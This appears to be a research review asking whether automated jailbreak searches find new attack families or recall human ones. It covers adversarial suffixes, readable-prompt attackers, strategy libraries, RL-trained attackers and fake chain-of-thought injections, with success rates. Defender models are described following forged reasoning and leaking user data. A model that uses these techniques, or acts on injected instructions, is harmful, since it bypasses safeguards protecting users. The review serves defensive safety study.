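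The result for lists is striking because no harmful text went into the search. The result for poems means that controlling the format is not enough by itself. The correlations partly explain the difference. When the researchers optimized the two suffixes directly as numbers instead of tokens, the list suffix outweighed the request and the poem suffix did not. The poem suffix worked on 66.8% of the harmful requests on Mistral-7B, which has weaker safety training, so the strength a feature needs seems to depend on the model.

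Zhao and colleagues also found some evidence in the other direction. They optimized suffixes on harmful requests and answers, then added them to harmless questions. One suffix often made the model repeat itself, and another often made it answer in the style of a program in BASIC, an old programming language. The BASIC-style answers fit with the code fragments Geiping and colleagues had noticed.

### Suffixes that suppress refusal

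Models also seem to have an internal signal for whether to refuse. Researchers can estimate it as a direction in the model's internal activity by subtracting the average activity over many harmless requests from the average over many harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues described this in 2024 and found that they could control refusals by changing the activity along this single direction.

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Lei Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how jailbreaks affect this signal. They compared GCG, two automated methods that rewrite prompts, and a set of human-written jailbreaks on three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. All four kinds of attack pushed the models' activity away from refusal and towards the pattern for harmless requests. When the researchers reset the signal to its normal level for harmful requests, all four lost most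 of their effect.

*Subspace Rerouting* describes another effect of suffixes. Parts of a model called attention heads determine which earlier words influence the next one, and certain heads react to harmful words. In an example from a small Qwen model, one suffix drew such a head's attention away from the harmful word, and the model complied. With an almost identical suffix, the head still attended to the harmful word, and the model refused. The two findings are compatible, because the refusal signal may stay weak when the head doesn't attend to the harmful word.

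### Do these explanations make suffixes a human discovery?

Prefix injection asks the model to start its answer with a particular opening. Of the jailbreaks found by people, it is the most similar to the adversarial suffix, because GCG's objective comes from it. Suffixes also worked on Claude 1, which ignores such requests. This is evidence that they do more than ask for an opening in an odd way.

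Other searches can also produce working suffixes without aiming for an agreement. Zhao and colleagues aimed for a list format. *Subspace Rerouting* changed the objective from the reply to the model's internal activity, moving that activity from the region for harmful requests to the region for harmless ones. People took GCG's aim from prefix injection, but suffixes seem to exploit a broader weakness.

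A more serious challenge to separating role play from suffixes is that both suppress the refusal signal. On that basis, they could count as one family, which people found first. But every attack in the experiment suppressed the signal, so a family defined this way would probably include most jailbreaks. It would also be little help in predicting new inputs.

Evidence from training is mixed. R2D2's training against GCG did not protect it from the past-tense jailbreak, which suggests that the two attacks need separate defences. But Lei Yu and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests even with the refusal signal suppressed, and reported better resistance to a wide range of attacks. A defence aimed at the common mechanism may therefore protect against several families at once, which training on examples of one attack may not do.

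Suffixes can also do things unrelated to refusals. Geiping and colleagues found a string of 256 tokens that made Llama 2 reply with a particular sequence of random digits every time. Other strings made it end any conversation immediately or write replies dozens of times longer than usual. A short string that means nothing to a person can control a model's output, and jailbreaking is one use of that control. No human jailbreak described so far depends on this weakness, so it seems reasonable to treat adversarial suffixes as a separate family and to credit automated search with finding its members.

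### Suffixes since 2023

GCG still works on the models it became known for attacking. Zhao and colleagues used it to generate 1,000 suffixes and report that the best one succeeded on 76.7% of requests against Llama 2, 94.6% against Vicuna and 86.1% against Mistral-7B. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers appear to have chosen the best suffix using the same requests on which they measured its success.

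Newer models seem to be harder to attack this way. *Subspace Rerouting* describes running a standard version of GCG for an hour and a half on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024. The search got the model to open with the wanted agreement, but the model then refused. GCG inherited from prefix injection the assumption that a model that starts by agreeing will carry on. This is only one run, but it suggests that the assumption does not always hold anymore. Panfilov and colleagues also cite preliminary evidence that GCG succeeds less often on larger models within the Qwen 2.5 series.

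A model that resists GCG may still be vulnerable to other suffixes. *Subspace Rerouting*, which targets the model's internal activity, reports success rates above 80% on four models, including Gemma 2 2B, and one of its searches took 16 seconds. The author tested no models above 3 billion parameters and warns that the method may not work on larger ones. Researchers have also adapted the search to produce readable prompts, and AI agents have written improved optimizers of the same general kind.

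Transfer rates from 2023 are weak evidence about the commercial models of 2026. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publication and expected their published examples to stop working. Even in 2023, the rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5 but 2.1% on Claude 2, so success on one commercial model did not reliably predict success on another. An outsider attacking a closed model still has to rely on transfer or on the model's replies, but its developer can run a white-box search on the weights. That search could find suffixes an outsider would miss, provided it aims at more than the first few words of the reply.

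## What does automated search find when it must write readable prompts?

Automated searches that must write readable prompts have mostly returned strategies that people had already published, such as fictional settings, expert roles and persuasion. Some of these searches were given no example jailbreaks, but they need language models to write readable text, and those models may have been trained on text about jailbreaks. It is therefore hard to tell whether the searches found these strategies independently.

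### Adding readability to the search

A defender can detect most adversarial suffixes because they don't look like normal text. They have high perplexity, meaning a language model assigns them very low probability, and a filter can block any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), short for "Automatically Do-Anything-Now" after the DAN prompt, tried to find suffixes that would pass such a filter.

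GCG starts with a full row of tokens and swaps them. AutoDAN writes its suffix from left to right, one token at a time, as a language model does. For each new token, it uses the gradient and the model's own predictions to shortlist candidates that could be both effective and readable. It then gives each candidate x an exact score:

score(x) = w · log p(target opening | text so far, x) + log p(x | text so far)

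The first term is GCG's objective, the probability that the reply opens by agreeing. The second is the readability term, which is high when x is a natural next word. Zhu and colleagues set w to 100. The program picks a token at random, favouring high scores, so its chance of picking x is proportional to

p(x | text so far) · p(target opening | text so far, x)^100

If one token makes the wanted opening 5% more likely than another does, this formula gives it an advantage of 1.05^100, or about 130 times, so it can win even if the other token is 100 times more natural. Grammar still limits the program's choices. In the paper's example, many words can follow "by", but almost the only readable way to continue "by inject" is "ing". The program mostly steers the text at points where a sentence could continue in many ways.

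On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN's suffixes had an average perplexity of 12, compared with about 288,000 for GCG's. The median for ordinary user prompts was 126, so AutoDAN's text was more predictable than a typical prompt. Zhu and colleagues tested both methods against a perplexity filter that would wrongly block 10% of ordinary prompts. The filter cut GCG's success on 25 new requests from 96.4% to zero, but AutoDAN's stayed at 88%. These rates count any reply that doesn't open with a standard refusal phrase as a success. When they labelled 600 replies by hand, they found that this method overstated success by roughly 10%.

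Readable suffixes also transferred better than GCG's when the search used only one open model. Readable suffixes optimized on Vicuna-7B got GPT-3.5 to comply 66.1% of the time and GPT-4 29.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% and 0% for GCG's.

### Which strategies emerged

Zhu and colleagues sort AutoDAN's strategies into two groups. In "shifting domains", the suffix moves the request into a fictional world, a foreign language or computer code. In "detailizing instructions", it adds specific requirements for the answer, such as a certain layout or quotations from a book. They attribute the success of the first group to mismatched generalization and the success of the second to competing objectives, the two weaknesses that Wei and colleagues had proposed. They write that people commonly use these strategies in manual jailbreaks, and that AutoDAN's search used no prior knowledge of them.

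AutoDAN may have independently rediscovered several known families, including role play and foreign languages. The evidence is thin because the comparison rests on a few example suffixes from Vicuna-7B, without a count of how many suffixes used each strategy.

AutoDAN may also produce these strategies partly because a readable suffix has to continue the request. Natural ways to continue a request include saying where a story takes place, which language to use or how to lay out the answer, so the program might often write such phrases even when they do little to get past a refusal. A researcher could check this by running AutoDAN with only the readability term and counting how often the same strategies appear.

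AutoDAN had some prior knowledge, because its readability term comes from Vicuna, a model trained on text that people wrote and on ChatGPT's replies. Some of that text may have contained jailbreaks. Still, nobody gave AutoDAN an example jailbreak or the name of a strategy, so it is a better candidate for independent rediscovery than GPTFuzzer, which started from human-written templates.

Also in October 2023, Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues introduced a different method called AutoDAN. It is a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps a population of prompts, combines the more successful ones and makes random changes. It starts from jailbreak prompts that people wrote, so role play in its output is not evidence that the search rediscovered it.

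*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists HarmBench results that show how much the genetic AutoDAN depended on the human-written prompts it started from. Against Vicuna-7B, it succeeded on 66% of requests, compared with 39% for human-written jailbreaks. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 0.5% and human-written jailbreaks on 0.8%. It improved on human prompts only where they already worked. GPTFuzzer also starts from human prompts, but it produced working jailbreaks from templates that had failed completely.

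### What people gave the attacker models

Other methods have an attacker model write the whole prompt, which makes it readable without a separate term for readability in the score. Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced one of the first, PAIR, in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). The attacker model receives the forbidden request and instructions to write a prompt that will make the target answer it. After each attempt, it reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), PAIR often succeeds within 20 queries, while GCG needs more than 250 times as many.

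PAIR starts with a lot of human guidance. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) says PAIR was inspired by social engineering, the practice of manipulating people into giving away secrets or access, and calls PAIR's instructions "highly sophisticated and complex". One version of those instructions tells the attacker model to use logical appeals and includes examples from earlier work. If PAIR then writes a logical appeal, the model is adapting a human-supplied strategy to the request.

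TAP, by Mehrotra and colleagues, extends PAIR. It tries several revisions at each step, drops any that have strayed from the request and continues from those that score best. TAP explores more wordings than PAIR, but its attacker model's instructions are similar to PAIR's and don't give it different ideas.

WildTeaming, by Jiang and colleagues, collects jailbreak tactics from real users' conversations with chatbots and has a language model combine several in one prompt. It may find a combination that no user had tried, and it can uncover tactics that users never announced as jailbreaks, but users came up with each tactic.

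*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that searches recent papers on jailbreaks, rates how new and effective each attack seems, and writes code for the promising ones. It also proposes attacks that combine principles from several papers. The system tests each attack on a sample of requests and reworks any that succeed less than 30% of the time. A second agent then learns which attacks work well together. Many of the attacks that Zhou and colleagues describe as discoveries come from published research and are new only to the system's library.

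Zhou and colleagues also compared several methods on HarmBench. Their comparison includes prompt templates by a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Prompter.

| Method | What people supplied | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Instructions and example strategies | 60% | 53% | 4% |
| TAP | Similar instructions | 60% | 66% | 5% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions and names of persuasion techniques | 67% | 76% | 2% |
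| Pliny's templates | Finished prompts | 63% | 37% | 14% |
| AutoRedTeamer | Published attacks | 82% | 69% | 28% |

TAP used about 700 model calls per request, compared with about 26 for PAIR, but did no better on Llama-3.1-70B and only slightly better on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Claude, the most resistant of the three models tested, Pliny's fixed templates did better than all three methods in which an attacker model had to invent its own prompts. AutoRedTeamer did best on Claude, perhaps because it could draw on a wider range of human ideas. Its developers ran the comparison, and all three models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of which method would do best now.

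### AutoDAN-Turbo's library of strategies

Liu and colleagues built AutoDAN-Turbo to find jailbreak strategies "from scratch" and store them. It uses an attacker model, a target model, a scorer that rates each reply from 1 to 10, and a summarizer that names the strategies.

The program begins with an empty library and 50 harmful requests. The attacker makes up to 150 attempts at each request, with no limits on its approach. The program then picks pairs of attempts at the same request. If one scored higher, the summarizer compares the two prompts, infers what made the better one work, and adds a strategy to the library with a name, a one-sentence definition and an example.

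Later, the program looks up the strategies that raised the score most after replies similar to the target's last one, and gives them to the attacker. If a single strategy raised the score by more than 5 points, the attacker must use it. If the best gains were between 2 and 5 points, the attacker may combine several strategies. If the gains were smaller, the attacker must avoid those strategies and try something else. The program records new strategies as it goes.

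This loop recognises and names patterns in successful prompts, a step people usually perform. Its evidence is weak because two prompts can differ in many ways, and the summarizer's choice of which difference mattered is a guess. The loop doesn't vary one feature at a time, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion changed only a request's tense.

AutoDAN-Turbo found 73 strategies with Gemma-7B as the attacker, 56 with Llama-3-70B and 21 with Llama-2-7B. With Gemma, it succeeded on an average of 56.4% of HarmBench requests across eight target models. Rainbow Teaming, an automated method that works from eight strategies chosen by people, came next at 33.1%. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on only 3% of requests against Claude 2.

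### How many of the strategies were new?

Liu and colleagues don't count how many of the strategies were new kinds, and the library's size is a poor guide because many entries overlap. Most of the 15 strategies they print from Gemma's library are forms of persuasion or role play. Two use the claim that rival AI assistants have already answered the question, two others rely on complicated language, and several combine a role or an invented emergency with a threat, a reward or a deadline. One includes a threat that the target may lose its purpose if it refuses, similar to the threat in the DAN 5.0 prompt used on ChatGPT in early 2023. None of the 15 uses a cipher, a low-resource language or a long series of example dialogues.

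The range is narrow partly because the program didn't start entirely from scratch. Its instructions to the attacker call for "unique persuasion methods". The summarizer receives a list of 40 persuasion techniques, such as expert endorsement, time pressure and false promises, and may use these names for the strategies it finds. Zeng and colleagues had earlier used 40 persuasion techniques to jailbreak models. The attacker doesn't have the list during its first attempts, but it later receives strategies the summarizer named using the list.

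The clearest candidate for a new family in the sample is a strategy that buries the request in a long description of peaceful scenery. It gives the target model no reason to comply, so it may exploit a different weakness from persuasion. To establish that it is a new family, Liu and colleagues would have to show that nobody had already published the idea and that it still works on a model trained to resist persuasion.

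The program may also have found a known family, the past-tense jailbreak, without labelling it as one. One sample prompt asks how a harmful event happened in the past, but the summarizer described the strategy as a mixture of role and scenario and didn't mention the tense. The prompt also gave the target a role, so it is unclear which part worked. This supports the guess that attacker models had written past-tense prompts before anyone noticed the pattern.

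The paper's other checks don't measure novelty either. Five people outside the research team mostly agreed with Gemma about which strategy best described a prompt, so the strategy names fit. Prompts for different requests varied considerably on a measure of overlapping words, but that measure, like edit distance, only compares wording.

### What human strategies added

Liu and colleagues also gave AutoDAN-Turbo seven strategies from published research, including ciphers, ASCII art and prompts that mix languages. They added these strategies either at the start or after the program had gone 3,000 attempts without finding anything new.

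| Attacker and target | Without human strategies | Added at the start | Added after 3,000 attempts with nothing new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B against Llama-2-7B | 36.6%, 73 strategies | 38.4%, 82 | 40.8%, 86 |
| Llama-3-70B against Llama-2-7B | 34.3%, 56 strategies | 36.3%, 63 | 39.4%, 69 |
| Gemma-7B against GPT-4 Turbo | 73.8%, 73 strategies | 74.4%, 81 | 81.9%, 85 |
| Llama-3-70B against GPT-4 Turbo | 88.5%, 56 strategies | 90.2%, 63 | 93.4%, 70 |

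Adding human strategies late in the search increased the library by 12 to 14 strategies. The program adds a human strategy to the library if it works, so up to seven of these were probably the human strategies themselves and the rest were combinations or variations. The search had apparently stopped finding new strategies until people supplied some from outside its usual range. This is some of the best evidence that such a search varies and recombines ideas more easily than it produces new ones.

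The effect on success was smaller. Most gains were about 2 to 5 percentage points, so a program can be very effective with a narrow set of strategies. The largest gain, 8.1 points, is doubtful. It starts from 73.8% for Gemma against GPT-4 Turbo, but the paper's main results give 83.8% for the same pair, which is higher than the rate after the human strategies were added. One of the two figures may be a misprint.

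### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo change the text given to their attacker models. A developer can instead train the attacker model by reinforcement learning, using the scores as the reward. The main obstacle is that a well-defended target refuses almost every early prompt. If all the prompts score zero, the attacker can't learn which ones came closer to working.

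In September 2025, Chowdhury, Schwettmann and Steinhardt of Transluce, an AI research organisation, published results for attackers they call investigator agents. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) explains how Transluce dealt with the shortage of rewards. Transluce sampled replies from a more compliant version of the target, then adjusted the score by how likely the original target was to give the same reply. It also trained one investigator on 48 kinds of forbidden request at once, so success on easier requests could help it with harder ones. Joint training also favours strategies that work on many requests.

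Burzyński and colleagues use a simpler method called Curriculum of Models. They train an adapter, a set of changes to the target's weights that makes it stop refusing. The attacker starts by attacking the target with the full adapter applied. Each time the attacker's average score reaches a threshold, the researchers weaken the adapter, until the attacker is attacking the original model. In their main setup, this takes five steps.

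With a separate attacker trained for each kind of request, the curriculum method had a higher average success rate than the Transluce scoring method or direct training in all 12 combinations of target and request. Its rates ranged from below 1% to 61% per attempt. The Transluce method did better when a single attacker was trained on eight kinds of request. Against Google's Gemma 4 31B, it succeeded on 60% of attempts at 39 kinds of request that weren't in the training, compared with 44% for the curriculum method. Both attackers had therefore learned strategies that carry over to other requests.

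The separately trained attackers seemed to arrive at similar strategies. Burzyński and colleagues inspected prompts that succeeded against Gemma 4 and found that many cast the target as an expert, professor or tutor. The prompts often presented the request as coursework, academic research or quality control, which gave the target a reason to be accurate and complete. In one training run that the researchers followed from start to finish, the prompts began as openly hostile scenarios and gradually became academic. The researchers liken these roles to persona modulation and to jailbreaks that users had shared online, and don't claim a new family.

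Burzyński and colleagues judged this similarity by reading examples, so it is unclear what share of prompts used a role or how often the attackers found a different strategy. The attackers also all began as copies of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, and differed only in their random choices and training requests. If attackers built from unrelated models reached the same strategy, that would be stronger evidence that the targets' weaknesses had led them to it.

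### Discovery or recall?

The main objection to treating any of these results as independent rediscovery is that the attacker models' training data probably included text about jailbreaks. People had been posting role-play jailbreaks for more than three years by the time developers trained Qwen3.5. Several attackers could therefore write "act as a professor" because they were trained on the same text.

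AutoDAN-Turbo provides some indirect evidence for this objection. Liu and colleagues continued the program from its library of 21 strategies, using different attackers and targets. With the original attacker, Llama-2-7B, the library stayed at 21 strategies against all seven targets, but with every other attacker it grew, to as many as 35. New strategies therefore seem to have depended more on what the attacker could generate than on the target's weaknesses. Llama-2-7B may just have been a poor attacker, so this doesn't prove that the other models were recalling jailbreaks.

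The best reply is that reward selected the strategies, at least in the trained attackers. Training text about jailbreaks describes many kinds, including DAN, ciphers and threats, and nobody told Burzyński and colleagues' attackers to prefer the professor. In the run they followed, training even moved the attacker away from openly hostile prompts, which are probably closer to what a language model would write if asked for a typical jailbreak. The scoring may have encouraged this move, because it gave no credit for vague answers and a professor has good reason to answer thoroughly.

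The reply explains why an attacker kept a strategy but doesn't explain where the strategy came from. Reinforcement learning can only reward prompts that the attacker writes. Many systems, including Curriculum of Models, also penalize the attacker for moving far from its starting point. In the ideal case, this kind of training gives each prompt x a probability proportional to

p₀(x) · exp(R(x) / β)

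where p₀(x) is its probability before training, R(x) is its average reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the untrained attacker uses a familiar strategy in 10% of its prompts, with an average reward of 0.6. It uses an unfamiliar one in one prompt out of a million, with an average reward of 0.9. If β is 0.05, the trained attacker will still use the familiar strategy about 250 times as often.

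A weaker penalty would favour the better strategy in theory, but the attacker has to write it at least once before training can reward it. If a training run samples 64 prompts at each of 500 steps, a one-in-a-million strategy has only about a 3% chance of appearing. AutoDAN's formula also multiplies a language model's probability by a measure of success, so both methods favour prompts that were already probable under a model trained on human text.

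The attacker therefore probably finds strategies through both recall and reward. Its training data makes some strategies easy to propose, and reward selects those that work on the target. A developer can still learn from the results which known weaknesses remain, but they are much weaker evidence that the search could have found the strategies if people had never published them.

### How to separate recall from reward

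None of these studies separates the two explanations, but a fairly simple experiment could. Researchers would train two small language models on the same text, with jailbreaks and discussions of them removed from one model's copy. Using only text from before ChatGPT's release would remove most of them. The researchers would then train each model as an attacker twice, once with the judge's real scores and once with those scores shuffled at random among the prompts. People who didn't know which run a prompt came from would label its strategy.

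| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both models converge on expert roles, but only with real scores | Reward is enough to find the strategy |
| Only the model that read about jailbreaks converges, and only with real scores | Reward selects a strategy that the model recalls |
| Expert roles are just as common with shuffled scores | The models write this way by habit |

The model without jailbreaks in its training data would still have read about professors and coursework. If it learned to mention them to get past refusals, it would have rediscovered the tactic independently. A failure would be harder to interpret because small models may be too weak to succeed as attackers, so the researchers would need to check that both models were equally good at other writing tasks.

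Burzyński and colleagues could first check the runs they have already done with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Attackers in those runs scored about as well as those with the penalty, although two of the three wrote almost the same prompt every time. If they also settled on expert roles, the penalty probably wasn't what kept the other attackers close to familiar strategies.

A different experiment could test whether these attackers can find a weakness that nobody has written about. Researchers would train a target to stop refusing whenever a prompt has an arbitrary feature, such as mentioning three kinds of tree. An attacker could not have learned this weakness from its training data, so it would have to search for it. The researchers would plant several such features, from ones that the untrained attacker includes in one prompt out of a hundred to ones it almost never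 writes. The point at which the attacker stops finding them would show how far training with reward can move it from the prompts it already writes.

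## Did a trained attacker discover the fake chain-of-thought attack first?

A trained attacker probably didn't discover this attack first. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a blog post from July, announced that an early version of GPT-Red, its automated attacker, had found a "novel class" of attack that imitates the target model's own reasoning. Other researchers had published an attack of this kind in February 2025, and two more entered a very similar one in OpenAI's red-teaming contest that August. GPT-Red may still have found it independently, but OpenAI hasn't released enough evidence for outsiders to check.

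Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some developers train models to use it to decide whether to answer a request. In a fake chain-of-thought attack, someone imitates this reasoning in text the model will read, such as a message or a web page. The model may then act on the forged conclusion as if it were its own. OpenAI announced the attack as a prompt injection, but researchers have also used forged reasoning to get answers to forbidden requests, so it is a jailbreak too.

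A discovery like this by a trained attacker would be unusual. OpenAI had earlier written that automated red-teamers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI used self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, the paper that accompanied the post, describe a loop with these steps. (Eric Wallace also led the 2019 work on universal triggers.)

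1. The program picks an ordinary task, a defender model to carry it out, and a place where an outsider could insert text, such as one search result or the body of an email.
2. The attacker receives a goal, such as making the defender leak private data. It writes attacks, tries them on the defender and revises them.
3. When the attacker submits its final version, automatic checks test whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
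4. The program inserts the attack and lets the defender continue with its task.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the defender does what the attacker wanted. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Without the reward for completing the task, a defender could resist every attack by doing nothing. The validity checks stop the attacker from winning by changing things a real outsider couldn't reach, such as the user's own instruction files. Ordinary programs do some of this checking and language models do the rest.

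When the defenders learned to resist an attack, the attacker's success rate dipped until it found another. Training against defenders that adapt may help keep an attacker from relying on familiar strategies, as other trained attackers tend to do. In the earlier example of an attacker penalized for moving away from its starting point, training left a familiar strategy about 250 times as common as a better but unfamiliar one. If the defenders learn to resist the familiar strategy and its average reward falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the unfamiliar one becomes about 90 times as common as the familiar one. The attacker still has to write the unfamiliar strategy at least once. Wallace and colleagues don't say whether they used such a penalty.

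In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. In an early run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

People still limited what the attacker could try. For prompt injections, it could usually change only one tool result or a few unimportant files. For jailbreaks, the researchers rejected any attack that already contained the harmful material and merely asked for something like a translation of it. They also rejected attacks that didn't look like plausible user conversations, which would probably exclude adversarial suffixes and many ciphers.

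### What the attacker found

Early in training, the attacker mostly told the defender to ignore its previous instructions, a prompt injection that people had used since 2022. It began using fake chains of thought only later. In the researchers' main example, a search result contains forged reasoning that cites an invented policy and concludes that the defender must run a command. The defender refers to this reasoning as its own, runs the command and sends simulated user data to the attacker.

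OpenAI reports that fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 95.9%. The attacks came from a training run that had specialized in fake chains of thought, so the GPT-5.1 rate is for well-developed versions of the attack.

GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the improvement doesn't show how well the model would resist unfamiliar attacks. The researchers also tested it on kinds of attacks and tasks left out of its training, and it resisted between roughly 50% and 89% of those attacks.

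OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.1 to rank instructions by their source, but the model still had almost no defence against fake chains of thought. This is some evidence that the attack needs its own defence and belongs to a separate family from plain commands to ignore earlier instructions. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had trained a model against fake chains of thought alone.

Most of the other strategies in the paper are familiar. Some attacks imitate system messages, and one hides a forbidden word by spelling it out in character codes. The example jailbreak presents a dangerous request as research for a novel, much as users put requests inside stories on the day ChatGPT was released. Some attacks exploit the scoring more than the defender. In one case, a rule banned Unicode symbols, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the scoring program counted as a violation.

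### Why forged reasoning works

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation of the attack. A model receives its instructions, the user's messages, web pages and its own reasoning as one stream of tokens. Developers add tags to mark the role of each part and train the model to trust some roles more than others. Ye and colleagues argue that models judge the role of a text mainly by how it sounds and largely ignore its tag. They call this role confusion. It leads a model to trust text that sounds like its own reasoning as it would trust its own conclusions.

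To test this, they had a second language model write forged reasoning for the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark. They tried each request once, with its forgery in the same message. Across six OpenAI models, this "CoT Forgery" worked on 60% of requests on average, compared with 0% to 4% for bare requests and standard jailbreaks. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on o4-mini and the two open gpt-oss models, and 17% to 52% on the GPT-5 models. It also worked on 74% to 92% of requests on three models from other developers.

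The plausibility of the forged argument barely mattered. Forgeries with absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. But when the researchers had a language model rewrite the same arguments in a different style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

The researchers then looked for role confusion inside the models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags for each role and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. In a conversation about gardening, it gave the model's genuine reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was still 85% after the researchers tagged the whole conversation as user text. On the harmful requests, forged reasoning averaged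 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's genuine reasoning.

The classifier's scores also predicted which attacks would work. Across 626 attempts, the success rate was 9% in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest. The result is a little hard to interpret because the researchers pooled the original forgeries with the restyled ones. Restyling could have reduced success in a way unrelated to what the scores measure, and the pooled data would still show a trend.

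Ye and colleagues avoided this problem in another test, in which they hid the same kind of command in web pages and varied only the text around it, for example by claiming that the command came from the user. The success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the command registered more strongly as user text. They used the classifiers on only four open models, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

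Role confusion could also explain fake system messages, commands hidden in web pages and the invented dialogues of many-shot jailbreaking. If these all count as one family, it is older than forged reasoning, and people still found it first. Geiping and colleagues noticed that GCG's strings sometimes resembled the markers that separate a user's text from a model's, so an automated search had produced something related by early 2024. But a defence against fake system messages may not stop forged reasoning, so treating forged reasoning as its own family is probably more useful to a developer.

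### Who published forged reasoning earlier?

The security company WithSecure described a close precedent in an undated post about agents built on GPT-4. These agents repeatedly write a "thought" containing an action and receive an "observation" with the result. The researchers typed forged thoughts and observations into a chat with a fictional bookshop's assistant. The assistant treated a forged list of the customer's orders as the result of its own lookup and refunded about $7,000 for a book that had cost $7.99.

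The post's sample conversation is dated 4 October 2023, and the work was public by 13 February 2024, when Sarig (2024) summarized it in *Manipulating LLM Agents*. The forged thoughts contained actions, not arguments about what the model's rules allowed, so they only partly match GPT-Red's attack.

*H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, February 2025) came much closer. The researchers took the reasoning that models display to users, altered it and put it back into the request. They tested this on 50 requests about serious crimes, each presented as a teacher's question. OpenAI's o1 refused about 98% of the requests without the attack and, in some cases, less than 2% with it. DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate fell from about 20% to 4%. The researchers warned that displaying a model's safety reasoning can be a risk.

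In August 2025, OpenAI held a public contest to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, one of its open models. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports more than 5,900 participants. Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui entered an attack called CoT Forgery. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, another participant, ndurner, writes that the attack added made-up deliberations about an invented policy to the user's prompt. Ye and Cui had also trained a classifier on the model's internal activity, and it classified the forgery as the model's own reasoning about policy. They presented the work at the closing symposium alongside other prizewinners and honourable mentions, but ndurner doesn't say whether they received a prize or an honourable mention.

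Other people were trying similar attacks. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, from an AI security team at the University of Chicago, also imitated gpt-oss-20b's reasoning in user prompts and repeated the forged text up to 1,500 times. Success peaked at around 1,000 repetitions and then fell. They credit Kuo and colleagues with a similar and more sophisticated attack. *Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-based Safety Guardrails* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes another entry to OpenAI's contest, which got past the model's safety reasoning by altering the structure of the chat. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similarly named but different attack, which adds long stretches of harmless puzzle-solving to a request.

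| Public by | Source | What the forged text contained | Where the attacker put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | WithSecure | Actions and their results | User's message |
| February 2025 | Kuo and colleagues | Altered copies of the model's reasoning | User's message |
| August 2025 | Ye and Cui's contest entry | New reasoning about an invented policy | User's message |
| March 2026 | Ye and colleagues | New reasoning, often about an invented policy | User's message or web page |
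| July 2026 | Wallace and colleagues | New reasoning, often about an invented policy | User's message or tool result |

OpenAI gives no date for GPT-Red's discovery, but says it trained GPT-Red's precursors over the six months before the announcement, which suggests early 2026. According to the post, OpenAI used the precursors' attacks to train its production models from GPT-5.3 onwards. Wallace and colleagues say this began with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. Even if they are right, a precursor almost certainly didn't find the attack before February 2025, and it could have found it before the August contest only if it was running months before OpenAI used its attacks in training.

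In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues call the attack "independently novel" at the time of discovery and describe the 2026 paper by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell as concurrent work. Wallace and colleagues don't mention the contest entry, which was about seven months older, or cite Kuo and colleagues. Ye and colleagues also call their attack novel, but do cite the earlier work.

GPT-Red's precursor may have been the first to put forged reasoning in a tool result, but the record can't show whether it did so before Ye and colleagues. WithSecure had suggested hiding malicious prompts in book reviews that an agent would read, but did not test this. Even if the precursor was first, it would have found a new way of delivering the attack, not a new jailbreak family.

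### Independent rediscovery or influence?

The dates establish that people published the attack first. They don't show how GPT-Red's precursor came to use it.

Some evidence suggests that the trained attacker rediscovered the attack independently. The attack appeared late in training, when the defenders had become better at resisting simpler attacks. Wallace and colleagues don't describe giving the attacker any human examples of forged reasoning. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, the team told *MIT Technology Review* that it had never seen this class of attack.

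GPT-Red also had unusual advantages in finding the fake chain-of-thought attack. It could sometimes see the full record of what a defender did after an attack. It was built from a GPT reasoning model, so it probably reasoned much like the defender. Imitating the defender may have required little more than writing its own kind of reasoning in the wrong place. Ye and colleagues, as outsiders, had to write prompts that made closed models reveal samples of their reasoning before they could copy the style.

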